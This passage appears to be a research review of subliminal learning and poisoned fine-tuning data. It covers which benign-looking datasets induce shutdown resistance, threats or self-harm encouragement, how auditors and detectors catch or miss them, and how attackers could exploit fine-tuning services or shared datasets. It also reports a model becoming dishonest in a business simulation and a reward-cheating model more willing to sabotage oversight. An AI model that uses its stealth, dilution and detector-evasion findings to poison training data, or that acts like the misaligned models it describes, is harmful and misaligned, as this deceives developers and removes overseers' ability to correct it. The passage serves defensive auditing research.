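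Counting every induced behaviour as a correct answer reduced the share of datasets that all three auditors missed from 44% to 28%. Both figures are higher than the original 20%, partly because the auditors had to choose from 18 behaviours. As a rough estimate, the same proportional reduction in the original collection would lower its 20% to about 13%, which would still leave more than 800 datasets whose effects no auditor predicted.

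This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the tradeoff, in which ordinary-looking data cannot have an unwanted effect. The researchers found counterexamples without relying on rare accidents or a specialist subject.

### Most of the effects are small

For each behaviour, Ye and colleagues present the most natural dataset that produced at least three reasonably clear examples of the behaviour and that all three auditors missed. Each model answered every test question once.

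| Target behaviour | Elicitation score | Answers with any sign of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Treating drunk driving as acceptable | 0.224 | 27 of 80 |
| Siding with aliens against humanity | 0.095 | 14 of 75 |
| Preferring academic careers | 0.090 | 15 of 81 |
| Losing composure under criticism | 0.059 | 11 of 80 |
| Encouraging self-harm | 0.044 | 5 of 80 |
| Resisting shutdown | 0.036 | 6 of 80 |
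| Threatening the user | 0.031 | 3 of 96 |
| Acting as if in the nineteenth century | 0.030 | 6 of 81 |

The drunk-driving dataset had the largest effect, raising the score on those questions by about 0.12 from the original model's 0.102. Each of the other datasets added less than 0.1, so the drunk-driving dataset's lead is smaller than it appears from the raw scores. The researchers chose these examples for naturalness, so slightly less natural datasets may well have stronger effects.

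Some of the answers look more confused than malicious. The three highest-scoring threats were all replies to users who had threatened the model, and the model mostly turned the user's threat back on them. In the nineteenth-century test, an answer that placed the model in the 1950s received half marks because the scoring accepts any historical period. The elicitation score also lacks the separate coherence condition that most studies of emergent misalignment use, which matters for a fine-tuned model with only 1.7 billion parameters.

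Among candidates that an evolutionary search's judges rated as highly benign, mean elicitation was between 0.16 and 0.22 for five behaviours, but between 0.01 and 0.04 for encouraging self-harm, threatening the user and acting as if in the nineteenth century. Ye and colleagues conclude that these last three behaviours are harder to induce with benign-looking data.

Safety training can't fully explain the split. Pretending to live in the nineteenth century is harmless but falls outside the stronger group, which includes drunk driving and resisting shutdown. How far each behaviour is from what the model already did may explain the split better. Before fine-tuning, the model never threatened a user or placed itself in the past on these tests.

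It is also unclear how much of the weakness comes from the need for stealth. Openly training the model on nineteenth-century speech would presumably produce a much higher score, which would make the frontier for that behaviour steep. But the main results include no openly bad datasets for the same behaviours, and the study plots naturalness and surprisingness only against each other, not against elicitation. It therefore provides many lower bounds on the frontier F(d) but little information about its slope.

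The researchers gave a benign appearance more weight than elicitation because it was harder to improve, which fits their view that the two aims conflict. This means they were not searching for the strongest effect at a given level of stealth, so a search with different priorities might find more potent data that looks almost as innocent.

### Small models, short datasets and specific behaviours

The search used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and datasets of about 150 examples. If subliminal effects add up across examples, as the additive account holds, larger datasets could be more potent but could also give an auditor more evidence. The study did not vary dataset size.

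A short dataset can be potent when its content is openly bad. Paulo and colleagues misaligned a model with about 300 pieces of bad advice. Their model was larger and their test was different, but the low elicitation scores are probably not due to dataset length alone.

Each search targeted one specific behaviour, and a preference for academic careers is not misalignment in any ordinary sense. However, the side effects tended to occur together. Of the retrained DSSE-1.1 datasets, 71% induced resistance to shutdown, 68% made the model endorse users' delusions and 56% made it argue for racing ahead with AI, mostly without being designed to.

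This resembles broad misalignment but may have a more mundane cause. The original small model often answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals. Ye and colleagues believe fine-tuning made it more willing to engage with those questions, which gives it more chances to say something that counts as resistance. Even excluding the three most common behaviours, 84% of the datasets induced at least one behaviour besides their target.

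### Some effects are ordinary, and some do not recur

The count of 6,575 depends on a comparison with the model before any fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues later found that ordinary post-training data was enough to pass the threshold for some behaviours. Part of the collection may therefore show effects that fine-tuning this model on almost any data would produce.

For DSSE-1.1, the researchers added a stricter test. They fine-tuned 40 models on random samples from Tulu 3 and required each dataset to score at least three standard deviations above those models' average. This is much closer to a comparison with a benign twin. The new release contains 6,915 datasets, but ten of its behaviours are new and the researchers also changed the judge and scoring instructions, so the total does not show how many of the original 6,575 would pass the stricter test.

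The held-out judge also couldn't correct for luck in training or sampling, because it only re-scored answers that the fine-tuned models had already given. A dataset that passed because of one favourable run could keep its place even if the judge were perfect.

Retraining gives a better check. When the researchers fine-tuned the model again on the 540 datasets from DSSE-1.1, 66% passed the strict test for their target a second time, and 75% passed the original, easier test. Old and new scores correlated at 0.96, so most effects changed little in size. The datasets that failed had a median original score of 0.089, compared with 0.103 for those that passed, which suggests that many of the failures were close to the threshold from the start.

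### Surprising datasets transfer less often

Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned five other models on the datasets, two from Meta's Llama family and three larger Qwen models. Most datasets (72%) raised the target behaviour in all five, and 82% raised it in Qwen3-14B, which has about eight times as many parameters as the model used in the search. The effects therefore don't all depend on quirks of one small model.

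But datasets with more predictable effects transferred more often. Of the datasets whose target behaviour the multiple-choice auditors predicted, 84% transferred to all five models, compared with 53% of those that all three auditors missed.

The simplest explanation is that the surprising datasets have weaker effects. The test counts a transfer only when the new model's score passes a threshold, so a small effect can fall short in one of the five models by chance. Differences between behaviours may also contribute. The share of datasets that transferred to all five models ranged from 55% for drunk driving to 85% for the nineteenth-century persona, and the 84% and 53% figures do not adjust for this.

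Another explanation, based on the difference already seen between prose and number lists, is that associations transfer between models and help an auditor make predictions only when many models share them.

Even random numbers can carry such associations. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's reported favourite animal by training it on random numbers with selected ones excluded. In this preliminary work, the most effective numbers varied between models, and even between training runs that differed only in random seed or data order. A reader would find such data nearly impossible to interpret, but whoever made it would have to tailor it closely to the model.

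This is a plausible reason why datasets that are harder to predict would work on fewer models. The tradeoff is only partial, because more than half of the datasets that no auditor predicted still transferred to all five models. Someone who knows which model will train on the data may not need it to work on others.

### How well people and models predict the effects

To compare the AI auditors with people, Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers, mostly at PhD level. They excluded four who failed to recognise a dataset that openly showed its target behaviour. Each of the remaining 21 judged eight datasets from a pool of 64. For each dataset, they first saw ten examples and could open all 150 or so. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset before choosing one of the eight behaviours.

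The researchers were right 63% of the time, but guessing would have been right half the time, because any induced behaviour counted as correct and each dataset induced at least one besides its target. To find out which behaviours each dataset induced, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two more models on it and counted a behaviour only if both models showed it.

The researchers named the target in 35 of the 168 answers, or 21%. Guessing would have scored 12.5%, so they probably did better than chance, but not by much. Another 70 answers named a different behaviour that the dataset did induce.

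GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model working at a high reasoning setting, scored 86% under the same rule, but that score overstates its ability. When the model did not name the target, it usually answered that the dataset would induce resistance to shutdown, which was true of 43 of the 64 datasets. Anyone who always gave that answer would have scored at least 67% without reading the data, which is higher than the human researchers scored.

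Accuracy on the target alone is a fairer comparison. The model identified the target in 57% of trials, still far above the researchers' 21%. More expensive auditors were not consistently better, and the cheaper versions of GPT-5.6 did best on some kinds of dataset.

The human results also support the surprisingness scores. Researchers scored 24 points above chance on datasets that all three AI auditors had predicted, but only 5 points above chance on those that all three had missed. One sentence in the paper appears to reverse these two labels, which would mean that people did best on the most surprising data. The sentence before it, the figure caption and an appendix all indicate that accuracy falls as surprisingness rises.

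Each group contains only about 42 answers, so the 19-point gap could be partly luck, but other measures show the same pattern. When the researchers learned the true behaviour, they rated their surprise at 2.7 out of 5 for the most predictable datasets and 3.4 for the most surprising. They also predicted the effects of natural-looking data less well, scoring 7 points above chance on the most natural third and 22 points above on the least natural third.

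### Predicting whether there will be an effect

In practice, an auditor has to decide whether a dataset will cause any problem at all, which is harder than picking the problem from a list once told there is one. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the auditor's task in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, some of them harmless, and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. A forecaster had to estimate the chance that a given dataset would significantly increase a given misbehaviour in a given model.

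Frontier models did poorly when asked for this estimate directly. On a test set in which half the combinations showed an increase, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the directly prompted models, with an AUROC of 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen case with an increase than to a randomly chosen case without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

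GPT-5.6 Sol thus looks like a good auditor in one study and a useless one in the other. The difference in task probably explains much of this contrast. An auditor who knows that an effect exists can look for the least unlikely answer, but a forecaster must also recognise when the data is harmless. The studies also used different datasets and measures, and the forecasters in the second study saw only 100 examples from each dataset.

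Chen and colleagues got better results by splitting the task into parts. An AI auditor searched the data and reported patterns that might corrupt a model, and a second step rated how coherently and how broadly the data pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combined those ratings with how common each misbehaviour was in earlier training runs and how often the model being fine-tuned showed it beforehand. Its forecasts reached an AUROC of 0.80 on models stronger than any it was fitted on.

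Part of the improvement comes from the earlier training runs rather than the text. Still, the rating of how broadly a dataset pushed towards misbehaviour correlated at 0.79 with the number of misbehaviours that increased. A more systematic reading can therefore find evidence in the data of effects that a frontier model fails to predict when asked directly.

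## What detectors with access to the model can see

People and AI auditors who only read a dataset often fail to predict what it will do to a model. Someone who also has access to the model can check more directly by fine-tuning a copy on the data and testing the result. In principle, this catches any data that changes the model's behaviour, provided the tester knows what to test for.

Finding a rare behaviour can take many answers, even when testers know what to look for. If fine-tuning makes 1% of answers misaligned, a tester needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. When the behaviour is unknown, testers may ask questions that don't elicit it, and collecting more answers to those questions won't help. Ye and colleagues point out that there are too many possible side effects to check them all. Several research groups have therefore built detectors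 that use the model's internals to work out what the data would teach it.

### SALVE looks for the prompt behind the data

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, Stanford, September 2026) introduced SALVE. Given a teacher's number lists, SALVE searches for the system prompt, such as an instruction to love cats, that would have made the model most likely to write them, without changing the model's weights.

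The search begins with a soft prompt, a series of vectors that replaces the words of the system prompt. Unlike words, vectors can change by tiny amounts, so gradient descent can adjust them to make the responses in the dataset as probable as possible. The resulting vectors are unreadable, so SALVE then prompts the same model, with the soft prompt in place, to repeat its system prompt in words.

The model often gives a generic reply, such as that it is a helpful assistant, so SALVE builds the reply one sentence at a time. It samples several possible next sentences, tries each version as a real system prompt, and continues from the versions that best predict a batch of the training data.

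There is a mathematical reason to expect the best-fitting prompt to be the teacher's own. Suppose that, with the cat prompt, the teacher ends 60% of its lists with a 7 and the other 40% with a 3. We can score any candidate prompt by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to what the teacher wrote. A prompt that reproduces the 60–40 split has a loss of 0.673. A prompt that gives 50–50 has a loss of 0.693, and one that overshoots to 70–30 has a loss of 0.696. Missing in either direction makes the fit worse. In general, for a candidate prompt s,

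average loss(s) = H + D(s)

where H is the randomness in the teacher's own output, which no prompt can remove, and D(s) measures how far the probabilities under s differ from those under the teacher's prompt. D(s) is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Two different prompts almost never produce identical probabilities, so with unlimited data the teacher's prompt would be the single best answer.

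This shows that the data identifies the prompt, but finding it may still be impractical, because there are far too many possible texts to try them all and a real dataset is a finite, filtered sample. Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from Qwen2.5-7B, with four animals and five runs for each. It identified the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. The recovered prompts lowered the average loss from 0.523 with no prompt to 0.437, about three quarters of the way to the 0.410 of the real prompt.

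An older method that also puts soft prompts into words named the animal in 7 runs, and no other method named it in any. The data contained enough information to identify the animal, but GPT-5.4-mini couldn't extract it, even though it read examples from the dataset and received a score for each prompt it proposed over many rounds. Some other methods found prompts that fitted the numbers nearly as well as SALVE's did, but those prompts were gibberish.

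### Data with an effect, and data without one

Real datasets come from several sources, so Hu and colleagues replaced varying shares of the animal-loving teacher's number lists with lists that carried no preference. As the teacher's share rose, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same point as students trained on the mixture began to prefer it. Hu and colleagues report that SALVE named the trait whenever the data still changed the student's behaviour. But the added material was also number lists, a much easier case than a mixture of code, advice and chat.

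SALVE also succeeded with the lists that had barely affected the Llama-3 students until Hu and colleagues used a different training recipe. Testing only the first students would have made the data look safe, even though it was unsafe under the other recipe.

The results suggest a tradeoff between stealth and potency when the detector has access to the model, one that hardly exists when the detector only reads the data. SALVE detected some data that had no measured effect, but it rarely missed data that had one. If that pattern held generally, potency itself would expose the data, and F(d), the highest potency available at detectability d, would stay near zero until d was large.

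The additive account of subliminal effects gives a reason for this. Gradient descent adds up the examples' small pushes when it fits SALVE's soft prompt, just as it does in fine-tuning. A dataset whose pushes add up to a large change in behaviour should therefore also give SALVE a strong signal.

The evidence is weaker outside this setting. SALVE named the animal much less often when the researchers gave the teacher its preference by steering its internal activity. Steering can change a model in ways that no short prompt describes well. SALVE did better where the student's behaviour had changed more, which fits the argument, but the correlation was weak. In about a third of all runs with steered teachers, the search tested a prompt that named the animal but selected a different one, usually because a more generic prompt fitted the numbers better.

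Hu and colleagues also tested SALVE on subsets of real preference data selected to make models sycophantic or misaligned. An AI auditor read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how the model would change. For almost all the student models, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt from which the auditor usually guessed the trait. On randomly chosen preference data, the auditor almost never guessed these traits. Some prompts contained invented details. For example, one about sycophancy also mentioned a dislike of carbohydrates.

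### A strong effect can still leave a weak signal

A detector that needs less compute provides some evidence against a close link between potency and detection. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average the model's internal activity over the training examples. They then add a multiple of that average to the model's activity while it answers test questions, and treat any change in its answers as a forecast of what fine-tuning would do.

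The method was tested on text that seemed unrelated to the preferences it induced. Keyword filters and GPT-4o found nothing in the text. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Induced preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
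| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast increases for pandas and Reagan are almost the same, at 12.4 and 12.6 points, although the real increase for Reagan was more than five times as large. The detector found the most potent dataset, but its forecast didn't show that this dataset was the most potent. The New York forecast has the wrong sign, but this may be weak evidence about hidden preferences, because fine-tuning on ordinary data also made the answer almost disappear.

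Wang, Xu and colleagues also report the best result across a range of multipliers as the forecast. An auditor who doesn't know the true answer would have to choose the multiplier some other way, so the method would probably do worse in practice.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues on different grounds that dangerous traits are easier to find. Its method, STIFLE, needs several datasets written by one suspect teacher on different tasks. STIFLE fine-tunes the same base model separately on each dataset and compares the changes in the weights. The teacher's trait should affect every dataset in much the same way, while useful skills should vary from task to task.

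Simple averaging would mostly find the skills, because they change the weights more. STIFLE therefore divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose three datasets move the model by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units along the trait direction, and by 2, 5 and 8 units along a skill direction. The skill has the larger average, 5 against 1. Dividing by the variance gives the trait a score of 150 and the skill a score of about 0.8. The full method also accounts for overlap between directions.

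In tests on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, STIFLE found a direction whose removal suppressed the animal preference and left task performance intact. A much larger change along the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. An auditor could therefore learn what the trait was without suspecting it beforehand. However, STIFLE always returns a direction, even when no trait exists, so someone still has to interpret it.

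STIFLE will miss a trait that passes into some datasets strongly and others weakly. Egan and colleagues consider this failure largely harmless, because a trait that transfers so unevenly won't reliably appear in the student. That is reasonable for a preference that matters only if it appears everywhere, but less reassuring for misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, as in the models that looked aligned unless a coding prompt came before the question. Such a model could still do serious damage in one setting. Egan and colleagues leave conditional traits to future work.

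### The toxic persona signal

Monitoring the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o might reveal misalignment before any behavioural test does. Wang and colleagues found the feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, then strengthened or weakened these to see which controlled misalignment. They named the strongest of the remaining ten "toxic persona" because it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters.

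The rise in this feature distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, in some cases based on the model's activity on a single question. The feature was also substantially more active when only 5% of the training examples were insecure code or subtly wrong health advice, even though the behavioural score was still 0%.

The signal at 5% could be an early warning or a false alarm, since a model that never misbehaves isn't misaligned in any practical sense. One result suggests that it is an early warning. The feature also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but on other tests it was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, so the feature reflected real misbehaviour that the main test had missed.

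Wang and colleagues caution that this was an easy case. They already knew the misbehaviour, had questions that brought it out, and were looking for the effects of a short round of fine-tuning. They also ranked features by their activity on the fine-tuning data, without using the questions. The toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were still among the top 100, few enough for a person to inspect. Confirming that a feature causes misbehaviour required the questions.

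### Signals that do not carry over between datasets

Li and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, measured the cosine similarity between the misalignment directions that different datasets produce, and found that the datasets don't all change a model in the same way. A single signal may therefore not be enough to screen them all.

| Datasets compared | Model | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
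| Medical advice and financial advice | Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.77 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.18 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.04 |
| Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | Qwen2.5-32B | +0.46 |

A detector fitted to bad medical advice should work fairly well on bad financial advice, but it might not flag a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Changing only the format of the medical advice weakened the match.

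This seems to conflict with the toxic persona result, because that feature also rose in the models trained on insecure code. Both results can hold if the feature is a small part of a larger change. Suppose two directions of length 1 each have a component of 0.3 along the same feature and are otherwise unrelated. Their overall similarity is only 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. A detector that tracks the shared feature would catch both models, but one built from the first model's whole direction would miss the second. The studies also used different models, and GPT-4o may have a more general misalignment feature than Olmo.

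### Auditing agents

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 access to a fine-tuning dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned one. The agent could look through examples, guess what the data was for, and question both models to check its guess. It then rated the risk from 0 to 10.

The test set contained eight harmful fine-tunes and five benign ones, and the agent audited each 20 times with each set of tools. The harmful ones included models trained on insecure code and on number lists from a misaligned teacher, and most of the others came from research on getting past safeguards. A standard moderation filter flagged no examples in most of the harmful datasets. The table shows how often the agent caught the harmful fine-tunes at three false-alarm rates.

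| What the auditor could do | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run a standard harm test on the models | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data and question the models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a harm test adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus data summaries and running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
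| Ten audits (reading and questioning) and a final review | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

Questioning the models freely was almost useless to an auditor who couldn't see the data. A standard harm test, which sends the models a fixed set of harmful requests, did much better. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught nearly as many harmful models as reading the data did. But many of the harmful models misbehaved only under conditions that appeared in their training examples, so an auditor had to read those examples first to know what to ask. Detection improved most when the auditor adapted the harm test to what the data suggested.

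The figures in the first two columns are less precise than they look, because each set of tools had only 100 benign audits and a 1% false-alarm rate therefore means a single audit. For the auditor with the most tools, allowing that one false alarm raised detection from 6.2% to 56.2%. The final review in the last row seems to help mainly by making the verdict less dependent on one odd audit.

Even if the false-positive rate were really 1%, it would burden a company that handles many fine-tuning jobs. If one job in 1,000 were harmful and the auditor detected 56.2% of harmful jobs, only about one in 19 flagged jobs would be harmful. Some of the false alarms had a basis, though, because benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The benign set also included the teaching version of insecure code, which an auditor could reasonably distrust.

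The number lists were the hardest to detect. When the agent correctly flagged them, it often did so because it mistook the instruction to reply only with numbers for an attempt to get past the model's safeguards. SALVE, by contrast, does best on number lists but has not yet been tested on most of the other attacks. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a current agent would probably do better on data that a careful reader can interpret. The improvement should be much smaller on number lists.

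### Costs and limits

The agent is the cheapest of these methods. Egler and colleagues spent about $1 on an audit that only read data and questioned models, compared with $120 for their average fine-tune. Averaging internal activity on Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds of computing, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. SALVE saves little or no computing, because fitting the soft prompt and scoring hundreds of candidate texts, each on 256 training examples, probably takes about as much as training the student once. STIFLE needs a separate fine-tune for every dataset it compares.

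Most of the methods also need the model's weights or internal activity. Companies that sell fine-tuning of their own models have both, as does anyone working with an open model. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through a paid service has neither, and can only read the data and query the fine-tuned model. For number lists, the detector must also use the same model that will be trained on them, since the lists may have no effect on other models.

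Access to the model is less help in working out what to look for. Wang, Xu and colleagues need test questions about the suspected preference. Egler and colleagues' agent looks for breaches of safety policy, so a harmless-looking change, such as a preference for academic careers, would fall outside its search. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses how quickly a model learns a behaviour as evidence that the model already had it, so the auditor must first think of the behaviour.

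Researchers have also tested most detectors on models that were not trained to conceal their behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with implanted behaviours, reports that such models often reveal the behaviour when an auditor asks them directly. *AuditBench* had to train its models not to do this before they were a realistic challenge.

SALVE and STIFLE depend least on a prior suspicion, but their main tests used data built to carry one trait. A single recovered prompt tends to describe only a dataset's strongest effects. Many of Ye and colleagues' datasets induced several behaviours at once, so SALVE might detect a harmless effect and miss a dangerous one. Hu and colleagues suggest recovering several prompts from different parts of the data, which might separate the effects but would require more computation.

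## What the evidence means for poisoning fine-tuning data

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released to the public, became less honest partly because of its training, although nobody had tampered with the data. The misbehaviour appeared in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, concludes that training in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents inadvertently contributed to the misbehaviour, but it doesn't explain how Anthropic traced the cause.

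Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, which did not repeat the misbehaviour but was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. At the highest effort setting, it finished the year with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. The models differ in other ways, so the missing training may not explain the whole drop. The blogger thezvi suspects in *Claude Opus 4.8* that leaving the training out also weakened the model against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack an AI agent. In Anthropic's computer-use test without extra safeguards, single attacks succeeded 7.14% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.46% against Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.7 in a browser test, but the testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7.

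Ye and colleagues attribute the effect to an ordinary-looking dataset, but Anthropic refers only to "training". It does so in a passage about training environments, where a model typically practises tasks and is rewarded for success, so there may never have been a file of prompts and responses to inspect beforehand. Even so, if the effect was discovered only after release, as Ye and colleagues say, a developer with full access to the model and its training missed a side effect that nobody had tried to hide.

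### Who supplies the data

A tradeoff between stealth and potency protects some people much more than others, depending on who checks the data and whether an attacker knows which model will be trained on it and how much other data will be mixed with it.

| Situation | Who can catch the problem | Does the attacker know the model? | Does the attacker control the share of bad data? |
|---|---|---|---|
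| A customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's service | The provider, mostly through automated checks | Yes, but usually without access to its weights | Yes |
| An outsider contributes to a dataset that others will use | The dataset's maintainers, then each developer who trains on it | Usually not | Only within the contribution |
| A developer's own data has a side effect | The developer and any outside testers | There is no attacker | There is no attacker, and the developer sets the share |

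### Customers of a fine-tuning service

A malicious customer chooses the model and writes the whole training file. No one else dilutes the data or adds a round of good training afterwards, so the customer can get roughly the potency that researchers measure in experiments. Subtle errors seem to reduce potency only a little, so the provider's checks are the main obstacle.

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories of harm, including hate, violence, self-harm, illicit acts and advice that violates its policies. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. No category specifically covers dishonesty or broad misalignment. Some typical answers from misaligned models, such as illegal advice or praise for Nazi ideology, would still fail. A claim that AIs should enslave humans fits the categories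 less clearly.

OpenAI is closing this service, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organizations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models already fine-tuned will stay available until OpenAI retires their base models.

Microsoft (2026), by contrast, was still adding features to its fine-tuning service in April. Its 2025 documentation for several GPT-4 models, *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, describes checks before and after training. Microsoft first scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and the job fails if any exceeds a set severity. It then simulates conversations with the fine-tuned model and looks for the same kinds of harm. Customers cannot change the thresholds. Microsoft also evaluates models saved partway through a paused job before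 customers can deploy them.

Insecure code and bad savings advice contain none of the harms in Microsoft's list, so the data scan would presumably pass both. The test of the finished model is more likely to catch them, because more potent data produces more bad answers. But Li and colleagues found that answers grow more harmful as prompts get closer to the training data, and a provider's standard questions may be far from an unusual dataset. Adding questions based on the customer's own data should help, as it did for the auditing agents described earlier. Egler and colleagues also list moderating the model's answers once it is in use, which can stop a harmful answer whatever caused it.

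It is less obvious why a customer would want a broadly misaligned model. Someone who wants help with a harmful task needs a compliant model, not a hostile one. The danger is greater if the customer builds the model into a product that other people use. A well-meaning customer might also train on a downloaded dataset without knowing someone had poisoned it.

### Contributors to shared datasets

An outsider who contributes to a shared dataset has much less control than a customer. Several developers may use the dataset, each with a different model, and each may filter the data and test the result.

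Number lists are very unlikely to work for an attacker who doesn't know which model will be trained on them, and even readable data transfers between models less often when its effects are hard to predict. The most opaque data is therefore a poor choice for such an attacker, who would give up potency for stealth.

Dilution also makes poisoning harder. Suppose an outsider adds 2,000 bad answers to a collection of 10,000 good medical ones, making 17% of the collection bad. If a developer then combines it with 88,000 examples from other sources, the share of bad answers falls to 2%. That is far below the 25% at which subtly wrong health advice misaligned GPT-4o, although smaller shares might also cause misalignment.

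Experiments differ on how well ordinary data protects against misalignment. In *Activation Oracles*, mixing bad advice with an equal amount of chat left only one of six models clearly misaligned. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) used the same proportion of chat with bad medical advice, but its Qwen2.5-14B model gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time. The two studies used different models and training recipes, so a developer can't assume that a half-and-half mixture is safe.

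Mixing harmful data with harmless data can also confine misalignment to certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* tested this with recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. These made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. With 20% poisonous recipes, the fine-tuned model looked aligned on the standard test but gave misaligned answers when a question involved fish or the sea. The rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of poisonous recipes in both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A model fine-tuned on mixed data may therefore do well on a test only because the test has no questions about the relevant subject.

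### Deleting, correcting and retraining

A maintainer who finds bad examples in a dataset will usually delete them. To test how much this helps, Epifano randomly chose some of the bad medical answers and either deleted them or replaced them with correct answers to the same questions. The other bad answers and all the chat data stayed in the dataset.

| Share of bad answers changed | Misalignment after deletion | Misalignment after correction |
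|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Each figure is an average of three training runs. The gap at 10% could be chance, and the true effect of deleting a quarter of the bad answers could be anywhere from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of 2. But deleting half the bad answers had little effect on the misalignment rate, while correcting them halved it.

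One reason is that correction leaves a smaller share of bad data. Deleting half the bad answers reduces their share of the mixture from 50% to 33%, while correcting half reduces it to 25%. That can't be the whole explanation, because correcting a quarter of the bad answers produced less misalignment than deleting half, even though it left a larger bad share (37.5%). Good medical answers seem to counteract bad ones more effectively than chat does. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added correct answers to new medical questions, the misalignment rate fell to 23.1%, between the results for deletion and correction.

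A filter that removes only half the bad examples may provide very little protection. It is more useful as a warning, since a cluster of bad examples from one contributor is a reason to reject or investigate everything that contributor supplied.

Deletion might work better with a filter that selects the right examples. Epifano deleted bad answers at random, but found that correcting the quarter a judge rated most harmful lowered misalignment by 3.5 points more than correcting a random quarter. Lee and colleagues, whom Epifano cites, removed the emergent misalignment caused by a mixture of risky financial advice and chat by filtering out the examples that seemed most responsible for it. Their methods presumably found most of the bad advice, but did no better than random deletion for six of the seven other behaviours they studied.

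Training on good data afterwards can undo much of the damage. Wang and colleagues used 120 good examples to realign a version of GPT-4o that insecure code had misaligned. Correct health advice also worked, although they suspect that good data from a different subject mainly suppresses the misalignment.

Epifano matched the repair methods on number of examples, training steps and amount of response text, which should limit the length effects described earlier. A short round of correct medical answers lowered misalignment by 12.5 points more than the same amount of general chat. Correct answers to other medical questions worked about as well as corrections to the poisoned ones. A developer who suspects the medical data can therefore repair much of the damage without finding the bad examples. This is useful because Epifano's attempt to locate them failed.

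Zhang and colleagues warn that emergent misalignment gives bad actors an easy way to misalign a model, but note that researchers can realign models quickly. How much this helps depends on who trains the model last. Later training may weaken the effect of an outsider's poisoned data even if no one has noticed the poisoning. A malicious customer has no reason to repair the model, and the provider will do so only if its tests reveal a problem.

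### Developers and their own data

Developers have the best chance of catching a side effect because they control the data, the model and every stage of training. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic filtered the training data and sampled several hundred thousand transcripts of the model's behaviour during training. Opus 4.7, the model with the honesty problem, summarized the transcripts and rated them for surprising or concerning behaviour, though researchers also read the summaries and related transcripts.

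Even when no one is trying to deceive the developer, screening can leave behind data whose effects are hard to see. Developers discard data that looks harmful and retrain models that misbehave in testing, so the side effects that reach users are the ones both checks missed. Unlike an outsider's contribution, this data may also make up a large share of the training for a particular skill, because the developer wants the model to learn that skill.

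A company that buys a poisoned fine-tuning dataset may not detect the problem with ordinary performance tests. In Epifano's experiments, every fine-tuned model scored within one point of the original on each medical exam benchmark, even though judges' ratings of the models' medical advice differed by more than 50 points out of 100.

Removing the data can also remove a useful skill when the same training produced both the skill and the side effect. Discarding a customer's poisoned file loses nothing worth keeping, but Anthropic gave up some of the business ability it had trained for and is now trying to restore it without the dishonesty. Correcting the bad parts of the training might preserve more of the skill than removing all of it, but Epifano's results concern written advice and may not carry over to training environments.

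### Is content screening worth having?

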